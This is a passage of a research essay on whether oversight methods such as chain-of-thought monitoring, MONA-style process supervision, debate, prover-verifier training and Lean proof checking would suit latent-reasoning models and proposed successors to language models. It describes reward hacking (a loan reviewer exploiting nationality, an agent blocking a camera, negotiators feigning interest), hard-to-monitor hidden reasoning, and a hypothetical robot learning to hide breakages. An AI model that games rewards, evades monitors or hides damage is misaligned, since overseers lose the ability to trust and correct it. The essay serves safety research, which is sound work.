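Latent reasoning takes place in a model's internal numerical states and never becomes text. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model feeds its last internal state straight back in as the next input instead of turning it into a word, and can repeat this several times before it writes anything. Recurrent-depth models, also called looped transformers, attracted attention in 2025. They run some of their layers repeatedly for each token. They can still write a chain of thought, but they can do more computation between one word and the next.

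The two designs allow very different amounts of unwritten reasoning. An ordinary model with 100 layers performs 100 steps of computation in a row before it writes a token. If it ran its middle 50 layers three times, it would perform 200. If it instead fed back 1,000 states using Coconut's method, it could perform 100,000 steps in a row without writing a word. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a more careful version of this measure, as part of a proposal that companies disclose how much unwritten reasoning their designs allow.

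In September 2026, according to Hashim, *The Information* reported that a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used recurrent depth, which would be a small step in this direction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny it but said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If so, Astra is much closer to the 200-layer case than to the Coconut one, and must still write down much of its reasoning on long problems. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

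Astra's written reasoning was nonetheless less informative than that of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation, which reports a decrease on the company's standard tests. The UK's AI Security Institute found Astra by far the best GPT model at working without a chain of thought. The post estimates that Astra could handle mathematics tasks of about 30 minutes this way, compared with the 5 to 9 minutes its general ability suggested, though some test problems may have leaked into its training data. OpenAI attributed the decline to Astra's greater intelligence, not its new design. The post expresses doubt that this could explain all of it.

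If OpenAI is right, the move away from readable reasoning does not require a new architecture. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models whose pretraining has made them better at predicting text also reason better without writing, and that some architectural changes add to this effect. It also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it writes, which weakens the reassurance of the previous March. The company expects its models to become harder to monitor as they improve. Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

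A complete switch to latent reasoning is far from certain. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* ("neuralese" is a common nickname for unreadable reasoning) lists reasons why companies might hold back. Recurrent models are less efficient to train because they can do less of the computation in parallel, and customers value being able to read a model's reasoning. Latent reasoning might also turn out to be readable. Some researchers train a second component to translate the internal states into words, but *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) calls it unclear whether such translations reveal as much as reasoning originally written as text.

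### Rewarding an action by its forecast value

The loan reviewer learned its trick even though the rewrite had its own reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards over a whole task, so training reinforced any rewrite that led to a profitable decision later. Adding a reward for each step does not prevent this, because it only requires that each step also look acceptable.

Farquhar and colleagues proposed a different rule, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

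reward now + expected sum of later rewards

MONA favours the action with the highest value of

rᴵ + rᴬ

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes the forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. Under MONA, with the same feedback, the loan reviewer stopped using nationality and made about the best decisions possible without it.

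A second experiment contained no text. In Camera Dropbox, an agent moves around a small grid with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the designer expects the agent to deliver one box. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then deliver both. If the honest route takes 10 moves and the trick takes 30, the agent earns about 0.9 points from the honest route and 1.7 from the trick.

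The learning agent was little more than a table that gave a value to each possible situation. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the overseer's forecasts from the behaviour of an agent that delivered one box, and varied how many moves ahead the learner could optimise. With a horizon of one move, which is pure MONA, the learner delivered one box and did not block the camera, because blocking it earned no immediate reward and no credit in the forecast. With longer horizons, the learner learned to block the camera.

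They then added random errors to the forecasts. When the errors were large, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task, but there was still a horizon at which it performed well without using the trick. The test was also easier because the forecasts came from an agent that already knew how to do the task properly. It shows that the training rule works without language, but provides little evidence about whether people could make good enough forecasts for a task they do not understand.

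The source of the forecasts matters a great deal. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewrite by having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and checking how profitable that decision was. The trick reappeared because the tone of the rewrite also influenced the frozen copy. Automated step grading has the same weakness when it scores a step by finishing the task many times from that point and counting successes. Many step labels now in use record what happened rather than what the overseer expects, so they don't count as approval in MONA's sense.

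MONA has drawbacks even when the forecasts are sound. The Go program AlphaGo won a famous game partly through a move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would have forecast poor results from such a move. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly find and correct. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as making an action look more useful than it is. A system could still learn to do this, so the overseer's forecast needs protection against judge hacking, perhaps from a debate about the action.

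### What needs text and what needs only separate actions

Process supervision combines rewarding what a system does at each step with examining why it does it. A successor to language models might separate these two kinds of oversight. The grid experiment shows that rewarding each step can work for an agent that uses no words and had no pretraining. The overseer must be able to tell the agent's actions apart and predict how useful they will be, and the training rule must keep later rewards from counting toward earlier actions. Some early work on language models already used such a rule. Uesato and colleagues treated each line of a solution as a separate episode in one of their methods, and Wu and colleagues did the same with each summary.

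Latent reasoning does more damage to process supervision of mathematics and other question-answering than to supervision of agents that act in small, familiar steps. If a greenhouse controller reasons entirely in numbers, a grower can still score each action, such as opening a vent, watering a bed or ordering fertiliser, without seeing the reasoning or waiting to see how the crop turns out. But if the same controller is asked to forecast next year's harvest, it returns a single figure, and a process supervisor can grade only that answer.

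The size of each step then becomes critical, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making it no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. If the controller could redesign the whole irrigation system in one action, the grower would face the original problem of judging something too large to check. Latent reasoning does not make the actions larger, but a more capable system is likely to be asked to take larger ones. The controller could write a justification for the grower to read, though this would also give it another way to win approval for a bad action.

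Splitting a task into sub-tasks falls between the two cases. The people who judged the book summaries never saw how the model had arrived at them, so a model with latent reasoning could have written each one. But the summaries passed from one level to the next had to be readable. If the model had passed up its internal states instead, people could have judged only the final summary, and only by reading the book.

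Overseers need text, or some other readable record that reflects the real computation, to examine why a system acts. Changing the reward rule doesn't remove this need. MONA removes the incentive that training gives for long hidden plans, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a system might follow such a plan for other reasons, such as a tendency it had before MONA training began. Suppose the greenhouse controller orders slightly more fertiliser than usual every week, and the grower approves each order because it looks sensible. A readable chain of thought might reveal that the controller was building up a stock for some purpose of its own. With only the orders to go on, the grower would have to notice the pattern.

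## Why the judge must be able to understand what the model says

An oversight protocol can work on a model whose reasoning nobody can read, provided the judge understands the answers, arguments and criticisms the model submits. Irving and colleagues tested this idea on an imagined debate about a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. They narrow the dispute until they agree that the "free functor" is the left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", that there is only one forgetful functor, and that left adjoints are unique. Alice still denies that there is only one free functor. A judge who has never heard of functors can see that she has contradicted herself. She can't reject one of the agreed premises, because she claimed that the lemma was the first mistake.

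Irving and colleagues were somewhat uneasy about this and expected readers to be too. They did not know whether people are good at checking sentences full of unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. They imagined a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge is good enough, but a real person might make more mistakes.

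"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proposed debates in ordinary language, but no program could hold one until developers began pretraining models on human text. If a successor lacked that pretraining, developers would be back where they were in 2018, with a system that may know a great deal but cannot explain any of it to the judge.

### Learning to speak from reward alone

A model would learn a language very slowly from a judge's verdicts. With a vocabulary of 2,685 words, there are about 10³⁴ possible ten-word messages, and a judge would reject nearly all of them as nonsense, so most verdicts would give the model little to learn from. Developers could instead let the listener learn the code the model invents, or train the model on human text first and then for reward.

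Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, tried both. A speaker network saw two cartoon scenes and sent a message about one of them, and a listener network had to pick the right scene. Both earned a reward when it did. People then took the listener's place. These are the results for pairs of similar scenes, where guessing is right half the time:

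| How the speaker learned | Success with its trained partner | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward, with a penalty for changing its language | 79% | 69% |
| Captions, then reward only for choosing among 20 ready-made sentences | 83% | 86% |

The speaker trained only on reward had 100 symbols to use. It and its partner developed a code that worked almost perfectly for them but meant nothing to anyone else. Training a speaker on captions first helped, but training it for reward afterwards damaged its English, a problem researchers call language drift. One speaker kept repeating the word "camping", and another used "tree" to refer to the ground.

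Drift can also change what sentences mean while they still read as normal English. In another test, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the scene. It once chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes, and its partner still picked the right scene. Training had evidently given the caption some extra meaning for the two networks, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture. When training could also change how both networks processed the images, the partner's success rate rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%.

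In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised to get better deals. When both agents kept learning during practice, their language drifted away from human English. Lewis and colleagues therefore stopped updating one agent and gave the other a round of imitation after every four rounds of practice. People could still talk to the trained agent, but it had learned to feign interest in worthless items so that it could give them up later as a concession. Keeping a model's English intact does not keep it honest, so debate relies on the opponent for that.

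In these experiments the reward depended on the task, and no judge had to follow the conversation. In debate the judge's verdict is the reward, and a human judge cannot understand a private code. But most verdicts in training would come from a model, so how far the debaters' language drifts would depend a lot on how that model learned to read. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained speakers with a listener that had learned from human captions and then stayed frozen. The speaker that did best with people succeeded 88% of the time with the frozen listener and 87% with people. A speaker whose English could still change succeeded 81% of the time with the frozen listener and 75% with people. A frozen judge that learned from human language therefore seems to limit drift but not prevent it.

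The problem persists with language models. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) notes that groups of agents often develop private codes, and that translating these into ordinary language is still unreliable. It proposes testing the vocabulary instead. The agents describe the same events and are then restricted to terms they apply in nearly the same way. With fine-tuned language models, this cut disagreements by 51%. A developer could replace one agent with a person to find out which of a successor's words a judge can take in their ordinary sense. However, the test would probably not catch the problem in the hat example, because Mike really was wearing a hat.

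The method in the last row of the table may be the most useful for a new kind of AI. Training taught the speaker only which sentence to pick, and the reward never changed the language model that wrote the sentences. A new kind of AI could use a frozen language model in the same way, without learning to write. But it could then say only what the language model suggested, and Lazaridou and colleagues warned that a more general language model might suggest nothing that fitted the situation.

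### Training a model to be checkable

A model that writes clearly at first can also become hard to understand with training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Its answers stayed right, but its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem, and became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave people 45 seconds to judge each solution. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

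Kirchner and colleagues then added a small verifier to predict whether each solution was correct. They told the larger model, the prover, to be either helpful or sneaky. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that it accepted. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, including the wrong ones that earlier verifiers had accepted, so the old tricks stopped working. By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions just as well as the original model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the original model.

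The method improved accuracy less than rewarding right answers alone did. OpenAI reports about half the improvement, and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* puts accuracy at 60% with the method and 80% with rewards for right answers alone. This loss is called the legibility tax.

Although nobody had rewarded the prover for being clear to people, learning to be clear to a small language model made its solutions easier for people to follow too, presumably because that model, the verifier, had learned to read from human text. The method worked when the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, although Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause. If the pattern holds, training a model with a judge as strong as itself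 will do little to make it write plainly. Developers who built a judge from the same new kind of AI as the debaters would have to make it much weaker than them, or keep some judges that read only what people can read.

In the 2026 follow-up, Kim and Lee divided the work between two models. The solver was trained only to be right, and the translator rewrote its solutions for a small verifier. The translator lost reward if it changed the solver's answer or made a wrong answer convincing. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both jobs. Some of that gap may exist because the single model had no room to reason before writing its solution. Kim and Lee showed that solutions can be rewritten for a small verifier with almost no loss of accuracy, but they used small, old models and have not yet shown that people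 find the translations easier to read, because they did not test them on people.

This division of labour would suit a successor that cannot write, because the translator could be a language model and the solver could be anything whose solutions the translator can read. However, Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if it reaches the same answer, whether or not it gives the solver's reasons. That is enough for a mathematics problem, because a valid argument supports the answer whoever thought of it. But if a solver recommends closing a hospital ward, the translator might write a sensible case unrelated to the solver's reasons, and the judge would assess that case instead. Both training methods also need correct answers, and both assume that words can justify the answer. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can hardly explain.

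### How much words can carry

In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on why AI more capable than people would probably be fatal to them, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) wrote that "Words only trace our real thoughts." He argued that speech exposes only a partly readable surface of thought, and that the processes underneath never get into any dataset. He concluded that training a powerful system entirely by having it imitate human words would be hard and probably impossible, unless the system became capable enough to figure out the humans behind the words.

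Two other points in the essay bear more directly on judges. Yudkowsky expects an AI's concepts to be so alien that little of its thinking would translate into ours. The other point is that someone from the thirteenth century could read the design of an air conditioner and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine depends on physical laws they have never heard of. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) makes the more technical point that sentences are a poor way to pass a model's rich internal state to another model, and that the errors add up over a conversation.

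A debater needs to convey only enough of its thoughts to expose an error, and under Irving and colleagues' rules, finding a single flaw in one of the opponent's arguments wins the debate. Although a critic could not teach a medieval judge thermodynamics, it could point to a badly sealed joint and say that the fluid will leak out there, which any competent metalworker could check.

That reply is more convincing when the judge rejects an answer than when the judge accepts one. If the critic finds no flaw, the judge can only infer that the design is sound, and that inference is only as reliable as the critic. Some errors also can't be explained in familiar terms. Suppose the joints are fine but the coolant will damage the ozone layer. The critic would have to explain ultraviolet light and the upper atmosphere to a judge who can't check either, and the judge would have trouble telling an honest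 warning from an invented one. Whether words are a sufficient channel depends on what proportion of serious errors can be explained in familiar terms, as the leak can. Nobody has measured this for systems more capable than their judges, and the proportion could well fall as the systems improve.

Irving and colleagues wrote that human reasoning routinely uses concepts that people cannot formalise, and that a judge might need a method of reasoning that no debater could convince them was sound. They also suggested that we may not want answers nobody can explain, even from stronger systems, which is a reasonable policy for a developer who can wait.

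### Moves, programs and simulations

A debater can also show the judge something instead of describing it, as in the pixel debates. A dispute about a move in Go would work the same way, because two strong programs can play on until the game ends and a novice can then count the score.

A critic can expose an error especially easily when the model's answer is code that can be run. Imagine that a model writes a very fast sorting program that no person can follow. If the critic offers the list 3, 1, 2 and the program returns 1, 3, 2, the judge can see that the program is wrong without reading the code. But a program that passes every test might still fail on a list that nobody tried, so running code, like criticism in words, can reveal errors but can't rule them out.

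Simulated outcomes are harder to use honestly. Irving and colleagues pointed out that if a simulation involves chance, a debater who supplies the steps can choose the random outcomes. Suppose the debate is about whether a flood barrier is high enough, and each day has a 10% chance of heavy rain. A debater arguing that it is too low can show five consecutive days of heavy rain. Each day is plausible, but if the days are independent, the sequence has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The opponent could respond with a dry week that is just as plausible, but a dishonest opponent could respond to a fair simulation in the same way. Irving and colleagues left the problem open. If the simulation takes little compute, the judge can avoid the problem by running it a thousand times with random numbers that neither debater controls, but would still have to trust whoever wrote the simulator.

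An argument can also mix prose with checkable objects. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) suggests training language models to state intermediate claims, such as explicit equations, that a checker can test with little compute, even when the model does not need them to reach its answer. More of the argument could then be checked automatically, and the judge would have less to read.

### Proofs that a machine can check

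A formal proof requires the least trust in its author. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. The check doesn't depend on the author's reputation or style, and the kernel has no access to how the author thinks.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 claim that extreme focusing of waves cannot last long. According to InternetUA's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the final proof dates from 18 October, and a Lean version passed the check the next day. OpenAI published both. The check would have given the same result if the proof had come from a person, a symbolic program or a system with no exposure to English. This is the clearest existing case of a judge that works regardless of the architecture that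 produced the answer. It also needs no opponent to point out errors, because Lean's kernel finds any invalid step by itself.

A proof can be verified without being understood. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen says the write-up of another OpenAI result spends a long time on routine preliminaries, then introduces the crucial idea deep in the paper as if it were obvious. He accepts that there is a Lean proof but says it "doesn't give me any understanding". That is a real loss for a mathematician, but an oversight protocol could tolerate it, because the reward depends only on a correct verdict.

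Even when Lean checks a proof, a person still has to read the statement of the theorem. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains, the kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but a person has to decide whether that statement is the intended conjecture. If it isn't, Lean gives no error message, and the result is a true theorem about something else. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, the model that had found the arguments also translated them into Lean, so the company did not need a human expert to formalise them. Checking that the formal statements match the original problems takes longer to arrange. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) looked at OpenAI's release of results on 372 problems four days after it came out. Complete Lean proofs accompanied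 42% of them, but nobody had yet confirmed that the statements matched.

The formal statement can also cover less than the accompanying prose. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, the structure that lets mathematicians do calculus on it. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof for one such space, but the six papers also state that infinitely many exist. A judge who rewarded the papers because of the Lean check would also be rewarding claims the check did not cover.

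### Questions with no checker

Mathematics is unusual because the statement can be made exact and the proof contains everything that matters. Most questions people would want to ask a very capable AI have neither property. Whether a town should build a flood barrier depends on how much it would cost, how the river will behave, whether the neighbouring village would flood instead, and what the town owes that village. Someone could write a formula for all this and prove that building the barrier maximises it. People would then argue about the formula, which assigns numbers to things like fairness, and no proof checker can determine whether those numbers are right.

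Evidence about the world is also hard to formalise. A proof that the barrier will hold depends on assumptions about the soil, so if a survey missed a layer of sand, the barrier can fall down even though the proof is valid. Yudkowsky points out more generally that the effects of an AI's output depend on a world that nobody fully knows, so inspecting the output cannot settle whether those effects will be good.

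Checkers can still handle part of such a question. A program can add up the costs, a simulator can run a thousand winters, and a formal proof can show that the control software never opens the gates at high tide. A successor that could not use English could supply all of these. The judge would still have to assess the soil, the village and the choice of what to simulate, which require an argument that people can follow. That argument could come from a frozen language model translating for the new system, if the model can be trusted to represent what the system has learned, or from the system itself after some training on human text.

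## How the protocols would fit proposed successors to language models

Some researchers have described possible replacements for language models in enough detail to compare them with what the oversight protocols need. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists paradigm shifts as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, alongside scaling up current models, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself. This section examines three proposals in detail because they depart from language models in quite different ways.

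### Planners, agents that learn from experience, and brain-like systems

Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes a planner that learns how the world behaves and then searches for actions that lead to a goal. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes its six modules. A perception module estimates the current situation from sensor readings, and a world model predicts how the situation would change under different actions. A cost module scores the predictions, using a hard-wired cost and a trainable critic that predicts later costs. An actor looks for the actions with the lowest cost. The remaining modules are a memory and a configurator, which sets up the other modules for each task.

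The world model learns from unlabelled recordings such as video, and it predicts compact numerical features instead of pixels. If a cup falls off a table, the model should predict that it ends up on the floor without predicting every reflection. Researchers call this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In *RoboJEPA* (2026), a person gives the robot a picture of the goal, and the system converts it into features. At every moment, the planner searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted features are closest to the picture's. The largest RoboJEPA predictor has 8 billion weights.

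*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build such systems at a start-up, AMI, and that he regards language models as a dead end. In September 2026 an AMI executive said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (ClawBeat, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, expect the next systems to learn mainly from their own experience. Such an agent would have one stream of observations and actions lasting years instead of a series of separate conversations. Its reward would come from consequences that it can measure, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. People could still supply reward by reporting results, such as whether a cake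 tasted good, instead of rating the recipe beforehand. The agent would plan with a world model that it keeps correcting. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof as an early sign of the change, because it started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the planned system will have no pretraining. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which also wants to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

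Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, expects human-level AI to learn roughly as a person does within one lifetime. *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (Byrnes, 2023) calls this actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. A world model predicts what will happen, an actor proposes thoughts and actions, and a critic learns from past rewards how promising each proposal is. Such a system would keep learning while in use. As of late 2026, nobody had built one with anything like human ability, so this is a forecast about algorithms, whereas companies are backing the other two proposals.

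### A hot dish and a cold tap

Suppose a resident asks a household robot to clear the kitchen. The robot plans to put a glass baking dish in the sink and run the cold tap. A second copy of the robot objects that the dish has just come out of the oven and will crack. The resident judges which copy is right.

If the robot is a planner of the kind LeCun proposes, its plan is a list of motor commands and a list of predicted features. The second copy's objection takes the same form, and the resident can't read either one. *LeWAM* (2026), a system that both plans and proposes actions directly, also learns without reconstructing pixels. Developers would have to train a decoder, a separate network that turns features back into pictures. The resident could then see an intact dish in one forecast and a cracked one in the other, but would not know which forecast to believe. The second copy also needs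 evidence that it can't fake, such as stored camera footage of the dish leaving the oven four minutes earlier, so that the resident can decide using an ordinary knowledge of glass.

A decoder can't restore what the features leave out. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that LeWAM's features omit visual details that don't affect how a task unfolds, which helps LeWAM model actions. A note on the dish that reads "don't wash yet, I need a photo" could be such a detail, because it doesn't change how the dish moves. Neither copy would then mention the note, and the decoded pictures would show a dish without one. The resident should therefore see the original camera image next to any forecast.

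LeCun has said of such systems that "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", quoted in VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*. Even if that is true, the goal may not capture what the resident wants. If the goal is a picture of an empty table, the robot can meet it by washing the dishes or by throwing them away. An objector can help with this kind of mistake if it can decode the middle of the plan and show the resident the plates going into the bin.

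The number of debates is a practical problem. Irving and colleagues wrote that a system acting in the world, such as a robot, needs "one debate per action", because each action can depend on the result of the one before. A robot that issues ten motor commands a second for 20 minutes would need 12,000 debates. At a minute each, the resident would spend 200 hours judging debates to get the kitchen tidied once. If each action were a larger step, such as "take the dish to the sink", there might be 40 debates, which would take 40 minutes to judge. LeCun's design could supply these larger steps, since the hierarchical version summarised in *VJEPA* (2026) plans over several timescales, but they would also be features that somebody has to decode.

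As with other uses of debate, the cost would fall on training, and a model of the judge could do most of the judging.

### Checking the five requirements

| What the protocols need | Planner with a world model | Agent learning from experience | Brain-like system |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns from a reward on its outputs | only with an added trainable part | holds | holds |
| The judge understands its outputs | fails without a decoder | unknown | unknown |
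| It has enough skill at the start | holds for acting, fails for arguing in words | fails without pretraining | probably fails at first |
| Training brings it near best play | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| What it learns persists in use | holds best if the weights stay fixed | fails by default | fails by default |

RoboJEPA learns to predict, and a person steers it by choosing the goal picture, so it has no obvious part to train on a judge's verdict. Developers could train a network to predict the verdict and add its output to the planner's cost, which would steer the planner away from plans the judge would reject. But the planner could exploit the network's mistakes even if the robot's weights were frozen, because it compares many possible plans. If the network wrongly approves one plan in ten thousand, a thorough search may find it. LeWAM also trains a policy that suggests actions directly,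 which gives developers another place to apply the verdict.

It is less clear that the other two designs would lack readable outputs. Silver and Sutton expect their agent to reason in ways unlike human thought, but that need not prevent a debate if the agent can state its case. The same is true of latent reasoning in a language model. They list dialogue among the agent's possible actions, so it might learn to talk. A brain-like system might learn to talk as a child does. It is unknown whether either would learn to argue clearly about a problem beyond the judge's ability.

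A planner could learn to act before oversight began. *VJEPA* describes earlier work in which pretraining on internet video, followed by a little training on the effects of actions, let a robot manipulate objects without practising the task. That robot could object to a plan by showing a forecast rather than writing a sentence. An agent with no pretraining would at first move and object aimlessly, so it would first have to learn about kitchens from the consequences of its actions.

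That order could be dangerous in a brain-like system. Byrnes expects its learning to be "finders keepers", meaning that if several motivations explain the past rewards equally well, the system tends to keep the first one it finds. The robot might already have the wrong motivations by the time it was competent enough to debate.

Nobody has shown that debate would train any of these systems to near-best play. Agents that learn from reward have an excellent record in self-play, though Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the earlier successes were in closed problems with precisely defined rewards. Memory alone need not be an obstacle. Irving and colleagues noted that debaters could carry information from one debate to the next without changing best play, because the game is zero-sum. But if the household robot were also rewarded for finishing the kitchen quickly, both copies would gain from letting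 a risky shortcut pass, and the game would no longer be zero-sum. Developers would have to reward the objecting copy only for winning debates.

### Judging steps before anyone sees the results

Process supervision seems to suit the robot well, because the resident can approve "take the dish to the sink" without understanding any features. Byrnes examined the version now called MONA, which rewards steps for their forecast results rather than their actual ones, and agrees that it would not reinforce small grabs for power that happen to succeed. But Byrnes thinks the loss of ability would be very large for brain-like AI, and "potentially infinite".

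The argument is that a system trained perfectly by this method would choose each step only for how the overseer would judge that step. It would write an email to get a good judgement of that email, for example, regardless of whether the project later succeeded. The overseer would therefore have to recognise which steps move the project forward.

Byrnes imagines an AI that, while designing an aeroplane, proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it tempers its steel at. An overseer can't tell whether this is useful without knowing the project almost as well as the AI does. The overseer must also pick the question out from perhaps a million similar proposals that achieve nothing, not just confirm that it is sensible. Requests for information are harder still to judge. A system that asks for $225 to buy a laser safety standard, saying it is unsure of a rule, may already know the rule and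 have learned that such requests score well. Silver and Sutton object more broadly to rewards based on human prejudgement, which they say usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance.

The best reply is to add a debate with a second copy of the system, which can have all the context that the overseer lacks. Suppose the robot proposes to move the recycling box before it runs the tap, which looks pointless. The second copy objects, and the first shows last week's footage of a leak under the sink. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, the second copy can also propose a better step. The debaters then search through the million proposals, and the resident only has to compare two. Debate also raises Silver and Sutton's ceiling, because the limit becomes what a person can judge with help from an opposing debater.

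Byrnes accepts that thorough AI-assisted audits would reduce the handicap but doubts they would eliminate it. Some of what both copies know, such as a practised sense that a dish is about to slip, would probably never become evidence they could show the resident. A debate about whether the robot needs some piece of information has the same weakness, because the dispute is about something inside the robot.

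*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) had already given a different reason to use process supervision, which is that it lets developers apply machine learning where they can't observe outcomes, as in long-range forecasting, policy and theoretical research. On such tasks a rival developer has no outcomes to train on either, so choosing process supervision may sacrifice little ability. This reason gives little support for using it on the household robot, because developers can observe within seconds whether the dish has cracked. Byrnes also warns that his critique may not apply to language models, and that process supervision might not have reduced the ability of the AI systems of the time, or might even have increased it. The critique is therefore a stronger reason to doubt process supervision for a brain-like robot than for a language model that gives policy advice.

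### When training never ends

Irving and colleagues called alignment "a training-time problem" because it is hard to repair an agent's incentives after training. Under these protocols, the developer usually finishes training a model before testing and releasing it, but an agent that keeps learning while in use has no final version to test.

Suppose the household robot was trained through debate to report breakages, and it keeps learning after the developer has tested it. It breaks a glass and sweeps up the pieces before the resident comes home, and the resident is pleased to see a clean kitchen. If the resident's satisfaction is part of the reward, this reinforces hiding the damage. After a few hundred such incidents, the robot may stop reporting breakages, and the developer's test results would no longer describe its behavior.

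Habits can also fade without a bad incentive. Neural networks tend to lose old skills while learning new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Sutton calls it "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital. A cure would help preserve honest habits learned in debate, along with any bad ones.

Developers could switch off learning before release, but that would remove much of the point of these designs. Sutton and Khurram Javed, the other founder of Oak Lab, argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations of it. A robot with fixed weights would be easier to test, but it might never adapt to the house it worked in, and a competitor could sell one that did.

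Oversight could continue as well. Buhl and colleagues proposed this for debate, and Silver and Sutton include a form of it in their design. In their design, a neural network would combine measurable signals into a reward, and the user's feedback would keep adjusting how it did so. Silver and Sutton expect this to correct many bad rewards before much harm is done, though it would not guarantee perfect alignment. Debate could improve the feedback, because an objecting copy could tell the resident about the broken glass.

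Continued oversight would be expensive if people did all the judging. Suppose a million robots each take 40 large steps a day, and people judge debates about one step in twenty. That makes two million debates a day. At five minutes each, judging them would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days. Models could judge most of the debates instead, and Irving and colleagues suggested checking such judges by showing the same debates to people. But these checks would have to continue, because the robots' arguments would change as they learned.

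The resident's verdict also has to come before the dish goes under the tap if it is to prevent damage, but waiting for it delays the work. By the time the resident has considered the objection, the dish may have cooled enough to rinse safely.

As a compromise, developers could keep the robot's weights fixed during the day, train it overnight on the day's recordings, and release the new version only after more debates and tests. Each round of training would then have an end, but the robot would adapt more slowly. Developers could also freeze the part that scores outcomes and let the world model keep learning where things are. This is feasible on paper because LeCun's and Byrnes's designs separate the two parts. But the scoring part takes the world model's features as input. If further learning changes what those features mean, the frozen part could start to score a cracked dish as a clean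 one.

### Successors that keep a language model

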